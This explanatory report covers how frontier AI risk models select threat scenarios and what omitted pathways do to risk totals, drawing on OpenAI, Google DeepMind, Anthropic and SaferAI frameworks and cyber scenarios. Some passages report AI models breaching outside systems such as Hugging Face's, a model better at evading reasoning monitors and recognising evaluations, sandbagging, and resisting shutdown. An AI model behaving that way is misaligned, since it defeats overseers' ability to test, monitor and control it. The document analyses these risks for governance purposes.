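# How threat scenarios are chosen for frontier AI risk models, and what happens to the ones left out

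## How a risk model turns scenarios into a total

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, the sort that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. They could help people do serious harm, for instance by making cyberattacks easier, or cause harm that nobody intended. A quantitative risk model is an attempt to estimate how much harm to expect. Its builders choose a set of harmful scenarios, estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be, and add up the results. Engineers have used this method in nuclear power for decades, but it is new for AI, and the builders still largely decide for themselves what to include.

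### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which AI risk modellers still cite, uses the ocean as an example. The hazard is the same for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the Queen Elizabeth. With AI, the hazard is usually something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, though it can also be a tendency in its behaviour.

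A pathway is a causal route from a hazard to a real-world harm. "Criminals use AI to hack companies" describes a pathway, but it is too vague to estimate sensibly. A scenario is a pathway specified in enough detail to estimate. For example, a ransomware gang of moderate skill breaks into small firms through a web-facing application, then demands money both to unlock the files and to keep them private.

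Pathways fall into broad risk domains. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the research organisation SaferAI. The method aims to cover the four domains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

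Much of this is misuse, where a person sets out to do harm and AI helps. In loss of control, the harm arises because people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. One possible cause is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU Code both use the term "loss of control", but according to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, policymakers still lack a shared definition they can act on.

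### The triplet and the sum

For Kaplan and Garrick a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario gets one row in a table, with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole table:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They reject the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score. Instead, they sort the rows by severity and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst row. The result is a curve showing how likely damage of at least any given size is. They define risk as the whole curve rather than its average, because "a single number is not a big enough concept".

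Anyone who has to compare a risk with a limit tends to want the single number anyway. The working formula is:

total = Σᵢ (frequencyᵢ × probability of successᵢ × harmᵢ)

Murray and colleagues estimate the risk from each scenario by multiplying how many times per year someone sets it in motion, the probability that an attempt leads to harm, and the size of that harm. For misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI might draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. The results can be added into a total only if the scenarios do not overlap, since an attack that fits two scenarios would be counted twice.

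Misuse models usually calculate risk twice, first without AI and then with attackers who have useful AI. The first result is the baseline, and the change from it is the uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to cybercrime. It defines the baseline as a world where attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest test task in the paper.

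Here is an invented example with two cyber scenarios.

| Scenario | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud, baseline | 2,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Invoice fraud, with AI | 3,000 | 8% | $50,000 | $12 million |
| Power-grid sabotage, baseline | 2 | 0.5% | $500 million | $5 million |
| Power-grid sabotage, with AI | 3 | 1% | $500 million | $15 million |

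The baseline total is $10 million a year and the total with AI is $27 million, so the uplift is $17 million, or a factor of 2.7.

The two baseline rows both come to $5 million, although one represents about a hundred frauds every year and the other roughly one blackout a century. Kaplan and Garrick objected to exactly this kind of equivalence. The $27 million figure likewise doesn't show that, with AI, there is about a 3% chance each year of a single $500 million loss.

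Suppose a regulator will tolerate $20 million a year in expected harm. With both scenarios in the model, the AI system fails. If the analyst had modelled only the fraud, the total would be $12 million and the system would pass. The uplift factor would fall only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.4, so a reader who saw only that ratio would have little reason to suspect that the model left out more than half of the expected harm.

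In real models, each of these figures is a range. Experts give a best guess along with the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and a computer then draws many combinations from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The output can support a statement such as "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that the spread of the results reflects how unsure the experts are about average values, not how much outcomes vary around the average. Where a few enormous losses dominate, they expect the method to underestimate the risk, and they recommend modelling such extremes separately.

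Developers also choose the baseline against which they measure added risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found them using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves with each new model can hide a large cumulative increase. If each of five successive models adds 20% to the risk of the one before, every increase looks modest, but the final risk is about 2.5 times the original. Loss of control raises a different problem, because a world without AI has no AI system to lose control of, so the added risk measured against it is the whole risk.

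### Four levels at which something can drop out

The broadest omission is a whole domain, as when a model of cyber offence contains no estimate for biological weapons. The method also suits some kinds of risk badly. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) lists misuse, accidents and structural risks, which are harms that grow out of economic and political forces, such as competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. A chain from attacker to victim does not describe structural risks well, so Murray and colleagues do not claim that their methodology works for diffuse effects such as labour market disruption.

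Within a domain, the analyst has to pick scenarios. The methodology paper's lists of attackers, targets and attack types allow 560 combinations for cyber offence alone, but Murray and colleagues built nine models in the cyber report. A combination without a model adds nothing to the total unless one of the nine explicitly represents it.

A model can also leave out steps within a scenario, which can make its risk estimate too high or too low. Suppose the grid saboteurs' 1% chance of success in the table is the product of three probabilities: a 50% chance of getting into the office network, a 10% chance of crossing from there to the control system, and a 20% chance of then causing a blackout. If the model leaves out the crossing, the probability rises to 10%, because omitting a necessary step is the same as assuming that it always succeeds. The expected harm then rises from $15 million to $150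 million. But if the saboteurs could also try an independent second route, through a bribed employee, with its own 1% chance of success, the true probability would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. A model that left out this route would show about half the risk.

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues start from the 14 attacker tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of how cyberattacks proceed, and leave out any tactic whose failure would not clearly make the whole attack fail. This rule is reasonable for necessary steps, but it does little to account for alternative routes that nobody wrote down. The usual remedy is a leak term, a parameter that gives the outcome some probability of arising from causes outside the model. The methodology paper sets this term to zero for simplicity, and Murray and colleagues say they do not claim to have included every path.

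More detail does not always help. An expert who answers one broad question, such as how likely a state-backed attacker is to get into a network, can allow for routes that no diagram shows. Splitting the question into named steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but Murray and colleagues concede that it will miss some of what the expert had implicitly allowed for.

The last level is the type of harm. Murray and colleagues note in the cyber report that attacks can cause psychological, reputational and physical harm, and that attacks on critical infrastructure may even kill people. They then count only economic harm, in US dollars, "for simplicity". *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, notes that money is a common unit for this in engineering, and using one unit makes nine different attacks comparable. But counting only economic harm means that a scenario can be in the model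 while part of its harm is left out. If the invented blackout would kill 20 people, then at 3 attempts a year and a 1% chance of success, the expected toll is 0.6 deaths a year, which the $27 million does not include.

Kaplan and Garrick proposed measuring different kinds of damage, such as lives lost and property damage, as separate quantities. The model then has no single total. An analyst who wants to add deaths from a biological scenario to dollars lost in a cyber scenario has to put a monetary value on a life, and should state that value.

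### Four fates of a pathway

Once the analysis is finished, each pathway falls into one of four categories. The first contains the pathways that analysts have quantified, which count towards the total.

Modelers may have described the risk from omitted scenarios only in words. Paté-Cornell (2025) remarks that qualitative assessments generally produce adjectives, such as "small" or "bigger than" some other risk. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues admit that their selection leans towards historically common attacks. Experts had suggested that AI might bring wholly new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks autonomous vehicles with AI-driven worms. Murray and colleagues reply that novel scenarios are probably a "fairly small part" of the risk over the next 12 months. That may well be right for so short a period, but a model cannot add "fairly small" to a numerical total.

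Screening out means excluding a pathway for a stated reason. The cyber report screens out attacks on critical infrastructure by hobbyist hackers, on the grounds that hobbyists generally can't carry them out. Because the reason is stated, a reader who expects AI to make hobbyists capable of such attacks can dispute it.

A silent omission is a pathway that analysts leave out without saying so or without giving a reason. Outsiders then have nothing to dispute, and often cannot tell whether anyone considered the pathway. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Without such a list, even the organisation may not know which scenarios it rejected and which it never thought of.

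Scenarios handled in any of these last three ways add zero to the total. Together they make up the unmodelled risk, which may be trivial or may be larger than the total, and we can't tell which from the total itself.

### Who chooses, and what the totals are for

The Code of Practice (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) leaves most of the choice of scenarios for the most advanced models on the EU market to their developers. Companies that sign up identify and analyse their model's systemic risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and repeat the process. They must also describe and justify their criteria for judging a risk acceptable. Independent analysts, such as those at SaferAI, build and publish their own risk models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues,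 2025) proposes that regulators require developers to do the modelling, that independent experts audit it, and that regulators compare the results with a risk tolerance fixed in advance.

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a developer, a regulator or a society is prepared to accept. Other industries state it in numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require certain safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These thresholds contain no estimate of how likely the harm is or how bad it would be, so there is often no official limit to compare with a total in dollars or deaths.

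Murray and colleagues want risk models to inform whether a company develops or releases a system, where defenders spend their money, which capabilities most need testing, and where regulators set limits. The decision to develop or release a system demands the most from scenario selection, because the modelled scenarios have to represent a large enough part of the risk. The methodology paper acknowledges that the scenarios needed so much detail that breadth suffered, and that a "total risk" figure suitable for comparison with a tolerance level is still an ideal. The cyber report uses "total risk" to mean the expected yearly loss from a single scenario. In that report, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, and suggest using them for relative comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first.

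## The criteria that decide which risks developers and laws consider

A developer has usually decided to consider cyber offence, and to leave out some other kinds of harm, before anyone picks a cyber scenario to model. Companies make that decision in a frontier safety framework, the document that contains their capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that helped develop the idea of these frameworks, lists twelve companies that have published one. A domain outside the framework has no threshold, so people at the company have little reason to quantify its risk.

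### Five criteria and four features

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has the most explicit test for which risks to include. A capability becomes a "tracked category" only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar list from Meta. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) describes four features of the risks best suited to such frameworks. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

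| Criterion | OpenAI's test | Nearest feature in the Frontier Model Forum's list |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables | Credibility |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | None |
| Severe | A plausible threat model leads to death or grave injury for thousands, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severity and scale |
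| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" | Heightened marginal risk |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Velocity and irreversibility |

A risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, so the test is stricter than any single criterion, and adding another could only shorten the list of risks. If each criterion correctly let through 90% of truly dangerous domains, and the mistakes were independent, only 59% of those domains (0.9⁵) would pass all five. The 90% is invented, and real mistakes would overlap.

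Three domains met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement means an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI tests each new frontier model in these domains against two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a qualitatively new route to such harm.

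OpenAI also has a lower tier of five "research categories", which fail at least one criterion but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. They are nuclear and radiological weapons; long-range autonomy (carrying out a task such as a cyberattack from start to finish with no human directing it); autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving, copying itself and gathering resources); undermining safeguards; and sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in an evaluation. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these areas, and to share summaries where feasible. The research categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

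### The case for a short list

Developers have a reasonable case for limiting their frontier frameworks to extreme risks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many developers also keep broader risk policies, and that a frontier framework adds a layer for extreme risks. The nuclear, financial and national security sectors likewise separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions, so that money and attention go where the potential damage is greatest. A framework that covered every harm a chatbot could contribute to, from biased answers to pandemics, would leave staff unsure which test results should stop a release. Google DeepMind (2025) gives a similar reason for its own approach, saying that it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance.

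This is a good argument about what should be able to halt a launch, but it doesn't justify treating the resulting list as an inventory of the risk. A stopping rule needs a few clear triggers, whereas an estimate of total risk needs every pathway that contributes much to it, including slow, familiar and hard-to-test ones. An analyst who bases a risk model on a company's tracked categories will leave out risks that the company excluded for another purpose.

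### Plausible and severe

The plausibility criterion keeps a company from spending its testing budget on purely speculative scenarios. OpenAI asks for an identifiable pathway to harm, but the pathway doesn't have to be likely. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that a risk can be credible but improbable, though it also wants developers to avoid becoming too speculative.

A recent case illustrates this criterion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. OpenAI had already warned in 2025 that a model able to get past monitoring or sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers run untrusted software) could compromise the company's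 ability to track every other risk, although such breaches would have sounded like fiction to many people a few years before they happened.

A pathway can't meet the criteria until somebody has described it, however dangerous it is. According to the Forum, some developers look for unidentified risks by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts from outside the domains already on the list.

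Severity overlaps with plausibility, since OpenAI's wording for both requires a plausible route to severe harm. Severity also specifies how large the harm must be, and the sizes differ a great deal. The last row below comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU.

| Source | Human harm | Economic harm |
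|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to "many people" | Tens of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" (cited by the Forum) | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |

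A hypothetical ransomware outbreak that costs $5 billion and kills nobody would meet the threshold in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators, but fall far short of the one in its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms. Forty such outbreaks would cost $200 billion, but the framework's definition of severe harm doesn't give a period over which to add them up. A risk model includes such a period because it multiplies harm by frequency, which is the number of events in a given time.

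### Measurable

OpenAI insists on tests because a framework built on thresholds needs a measurement to compare with each threshold. If no test tracks the danger, a rule such as "add safeguards at level High" is never triggered.

Measurability is a difficult criterion because it describes the developer's instruments, while the other criteria describe the harm. Misalignment is especially hard to measure because it concerns what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Progress in AI can make this harder. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI developers' safety documents, covers the latest one from OpenAI. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading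 monitors that read its written reasoning. If that continues, evaluations will become a less accurate measure of potential harm. Misalignment will then move further from qualifying as a tracked category because models have become harder to test, which should increase concern about it.

In its framework, OpenAI treats a misaligned model and a malicious user as two possible causes of a tracked harm, such as a catastrophic cyberattack, and plans separate safeguards against each. If it suspects a model of sandbagging, it can try to draw out the model's full ability or assume a conservative upper bound. But a misaligned system that copied itself, resisted shutdown and did severe damage through ordinary crime, without using any tracked capability, would fall under autonomous replication. OpenAI keeps that as a research category because it considers the threat models not yet mature enough.

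In the same revision, OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons from the tracked to the research list, partly because the risk is hard to measure. It explained that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and it pointed to physical barriers such as access to fissile material. The difficulty of getting fissile material is evidence that the risk is low, while the need for classified work only shows that OpenAI can't assess it. An estimate of how much risk the move left out should therefore give weight to the material barrier and very little to classification.

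None of the Frontier Model Forum's four features requires a risk to be measurable. The Forum lists "advanced autonomous behavior" as one of three domains on which developers are reaching consensus, alongside cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It acknowledges that there are no established methods for assessing autonomous behavior. Developers can evidently keep a domain on the main list before they know how to test for it.

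### Net new

Developers don't want to be blamed for harm that a search engine would have enabled just as well. OpenAI therefore compares the outcome with what people could do without frontier AI, and gives 2021 as an example baseline year.

Whether an outcome counts as new depends largely on how it is described. Criminals were committing invoice fraud long before 2021, so invoice fraud itself isn't new, but invoice fraud at five times the volume and a tenth of the cost might be, because OpenAI's wording covers scale, actor and cost. Its High threshold, which concerns increases in existing risks, also suggests that OpenAI interprets the criterion broadly. Someone who read the same wording more strictly could end up with a very different list of risks.

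A strict net-new test can exclude the larger risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose fraud costs the world $1 trillion a year and AI raises that by 20%, through methods and criminals much like today's. That adds $200 billion a year. Suppose AI also makes possible a new kind of attack with a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, or an expected $5 billion a year. The test would include the new attack and exclude the added fraud, even though the fraud's expected harm is forty times as large. A company might reasonably focus on the new attack anyway, because police, banks and insurers already deal with fraud. But an estimate of the total harm AI adds would miss nearly all of it if it left out the fraud.

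A clear advantage of the fixed date is that a developer can't make a danger look old merely because last year's AI models already posed it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI gave itself more room by allowing itself to relax its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The provision affects the safeguards for a domain but leaves the domain on the list. Even so, the Forum warns that measuring against what competitors have already released can lead to "risk creep". Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the revised framework, and noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

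### Instantaneous or irremediable

The speed of a harm matters because it determines whether anyone can react. If harm from a model builds up over a year, the developer can withdraw the model and legislators can pass a law, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fast-moving risks typically give developers too little warning to respond in time, which is a reason to put safeguards in place beforehand.

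Suppose that companies, armies and ministries hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time, because the systems decide faster and usually better, until people can no longer take back control of those decisions. Koessler and Schuett's category of structural risks would cover this. OpenAI's criterion requires an outcome to be instantaneous or irremediable. This outcome is not instantaneous, but it might still qualify because the end state could be beyond remedy. However, the criterion applies to an outcome "once realized", and it is hard to say when that happens here. Each handover would look reversible at the time, so a team checking one model before release would be unlikely to find anything irremediable about that release.

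Developers could reply that a framework for approving individual models is the wrong tool for a change that thousands of organisations bring about with many companies' products. That seems right, as withholding one model would probably change little. It justifies the lack of a threshold, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman treat humanity's control over its own future as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The nearest tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is AI self-improvement, where the concern is a rapid acceleration that outruns oversight, and the framework has no category for a gradual loss of control.

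### Domains that developers added, dropped or moved

The criteria do not settle which risks companies track, since companies that apply similar ones can arrive at different lists or later change them. OpenAI, for example, tracked persuasion under the first version of its framework and removed it in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached the "medium" level, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted.

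OpenAI gave several reasons for leaving out persuasion risks. Its usage rules already prohibit political manipulation, it investigates influence operations that use its products, and it believes many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also said these risks don't fit the criteria for inclusion, citing its definition of severe harm, but it did not explain why extreme persuasive ability would fall short of that definition.

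Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He agrees that society has to do part of the work, but he quotes the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to get "almost anyone" to act on a belief. A model that persuasive would very likely be able to cause harm on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI may have come to doubt that any model would become that persuasive, but that would be an argument about plausibility, which OpenAI doesn't make in its framework.

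Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its framework as a Critical Capability Level, a point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers misuse of a model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations for this, including studies with human participants. Two leading developers with much the same technology thus disagreed in the same year about whether a whole domain belonged in their frameworks.

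Developers have also changed how they handle loss of control. OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as a single category. In 2025 it split that category, tracking AI self-improvement as a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk" and making long-range autonomy and autonomous replication research categories. Google DeepMind's September 2025 update extended its safety reviews to cases where a model might resist human shutdown or control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025).

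The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, from April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that this version merges the misalignment domain with the one for machine-learning research and development. It judges the update an improvement overall, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. Both companies now tie much of their concern about control to AI that automates AI research. That pathway deserves the attention, but it may not represent all the other ways of losing control. Version 3.1 also adds another kind of threshold in certain domains, called "Tracked Capability Levels", which are unrelated to OpenAI's tracked categories.

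Anthropic has changed the form of its Responsible Scaling Policy more than once this year. The original 2023 policy, the first framework of this kind, matched capability levels with required safeguards (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February, and the version in force since July devotes much of its space to Risk Reports and their external review (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review. A reviewer can more easily object that a domain is missing from a report that has to discuss risk in prose than from a table of thresholds.

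### OpenAI's rewrite in 2026

In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The company had just announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In its own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI calls for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

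The changes it describes affect when OpenAI looks for danger but don't alter its list of domains. OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, isolates risky work from the internet more strictly, and monitors more of its training and evaluation runs. In September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify these practices. By November, it had set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

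A risk model in which every pathway starts with a customer misusing a released product does not cover the Hugging Face breach, because no customer was involved and OpenAI hadn't released the AI model.

The tracked categories had not changed by mid-November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that month's release, still assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes the card as rating both new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and Astra, the stronger of the two, High for self-improvement. The card also covers deception and alignment at length, but OpenAI reports those results outside the tracked categories and gives them no High or Critical rating.

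### The legal lists

Laws can't fully correct the companies' choices, because lawmakers started from the same documents. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. When a risk domain appears in both a statute and a company framework, lawmakers and companies did not necessarily choose it independently.

Legal duties have widened the list of risks that OpenAI considers. The EU Code of Practice names four systemic risks, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a category for each.

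| Domain | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research category | Included with biological and chemical; threat models still in development |
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Other loss of control | Research categories | Three risk tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
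| Manipulation | Removed | Included, "exploratory", no separate tiers |

Manipulation is being considered again, but only to a limited extent. OpenAI states that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three legal categories, but that its approach to manipulation is still in the early stages. It expects monitoring after release to be more useful for this category than testing beforehand. A domain can therefore appear on a legal list and in a company's compliance document without being counted in any total estimate of risk.

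Unlike the Code, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk largely by the size of the outcome. The wording OpenAI uses to comply covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. It also counts as loss of control any autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This wording includes far less severe outcomes than the Preparedness Framework does, and it does not require the outcome to be new or a test for it to exist. But the phrase "single incident" excludes much of the same harm as "instantaneous". A million AI-assisted frauds of $5,000 each would total $5 billion, though no single incident would come near the threshold, and a gradual loss of human control may not involve any incident at all.

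The EU's category of manipulation has no such limit. As OpenAI describes it, the category includes campaigns that undermine democratic processes, which can take years. The Code also requires companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, and it is the only provision in these lists aimed at domains nobody has yet identified. Its effect depends on how hard companies look, and Ziosi and colleagues' finding that most organisations keep no systematic list of misuse scenarios is discouraging.

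## Representative scenarios in cyber risk models

Cyber offence appears on both the company and legal lists. It is also the domain where outsiders can best follow how analysts choose scenarios, because SaferAI published its selection procedure along with its nine cyber models. Murray and colleagues call the modelled attacks "representative scenarios". The nine models support a conclusion about cyber risk in general only if these attacks are representative of the hundreds that have no model.

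A set of scenarios can be representative in at least three senses. It can be typical of past events, so that most recorded attacks resemble something in the set. It can account for most of the risk, so that adding the missing attacks would barely change the total. Or it can cover the range of cases by including every main kind of attacker, target and method. For example, the typical fire in a city might be a pan of burning oil, while most of the deaths come from fires that start at night. A set that covers the range would include a chemical warehouse fire, even if the city has never had one.

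Which sense of "representative" matters depends on how the model is used. Someone checking it against crime statistics wants typical attacks, because those are the ones the statistics cover. A regulator comparing total risk with a limit needs scenarios that account for most of the risk. A security team looking for gaps in its defences needs a wide range of attacks, and may not mind that some are rare.

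### From 560 combinations to nine models

SaferAI's team describes an attack by who carries it out, whom it hits and how it works. They considered adding the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence, but decided that the first three dimensions largely determine both. For attackers, they use a five-level scale of "operational capacity" from RAND, a US research institute. The scale runs from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). For targets, they start from US and British government lists of critical infrastructure sectors.

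For methods, they start from seven attack types that Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). These are phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting messages between two parties), SQL injection (entering database commands into a web form), zero-day attacks (using a flaw unknown to the software's maker) and cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page for visitors' browsers to run).

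Murray and colleagues don't show how they reach 560 combinations, but the figure matches 5 attacker levels × 16 sectors on the US list × 7 attack types. Modelling them all was unrealistic. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and each expert had to supply 50 estimates, one for each of the model's ten parameters at each of five levels of AI capability. At that rate, 560 scenarios would take 28,000 estimates per expert, and the procedure has two rounds.

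Before choosing scenarios, the team merged the sectors into four groups of similar targets. They also worked with cybersecurity experts to replace the seven attack types with fuller descriptions, because some types, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack. They paired attackers with targets first and then added methods.

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues used four principles to narrow the list of scenarios. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, removed combinations they considered unrealistic, and dropped scenarios that closely resembled others. They also kept only attacks where they expected AI to make a non-negligible difference to the success rate, the number of attacks or the strength of the defences that attackers can take on. Four cybersecurity experts with complementary backgrounds helped refine the list over several rounds.

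The table's last column shows whether the expected yearly loss rose or fell when the team gave attackers the best AI of autumn 2025.

| | Attacker | Target | Method | With 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a real invoice | Up |
| 2 | OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools and similar holders of data | Buying stolen logins, copying data, threatening to publish it | Up |
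| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium firms | Phishing to install password-stealing software, then selling the logins | Up |
| 4 | OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecom firms | Denial of service, sometimes with a ransom demand | Up |
| 5 | OC3 | Small firms | Ransomware through a flaw in a public web application | Up |
| 6 | OC3 | Large firms | The same | Down |
| 7 | OC4: a leading state-level cyber institution | A regional electricity distributor | Crossing from office network to control systems, then cutting power | Up |
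| 8 | OC4 | A multi-state electric utility | The same, on a larger scale | Up |
| 9 | OC5: the top cyber unit of a leading state | A large weapons and aerospace contractor | Stealing designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Down |

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also give novelty as a reason for picking a scenario, meaning that the attack was impossible before AI. Novelty isn't among the four principles in the cyber report. The closest equivalent there is the pairing of scenarios 5 and 6, and of 7 and 8, which the team included to see whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger and better-defended victims. That is a good research question, but it means four of the nine scenarios cover only two attacks, each at two sizes, which makes it hard to treat the set as a cross-section of cyber risk.

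### How representative the nine are

The team favoured documented attacks, so the six criminal scenarios are almost bound to be typical of past attacks. Each scenario has named precedents. In one precedent for the invoice scenario, a California couple diverted $2.8 million by changing the details on a health insurance invoice.

The two power-grid scenarios are different. In the larger one, attackers open the breakers at about 30 substations and cut off power to roughly a million customers. The precedents come from separate incidents: a 2025 flaw in Fortinet's security products, a 2017 campaign against Western energy companies, malware used in Ukraine in 2022, and the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel network. None of the cited incidents contains the whole sequence.

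"Typical" attacks are also drawn only from those that somebody noticed and reported. Murray and colleagues point out that victims keep quiet to protect their reputations and that attackers mostly publicise their successes. Espionage is probably missing from the records more often than ransomware, because a spy can copy a contractor's files for years without being detected, while a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. Typical attacks also change over time. In both ransomware models the gang steals files and encrypts them, but Cl0p, one of the gangs in the report's examples, increasingly skips the encryption and just threatens to publish the files.

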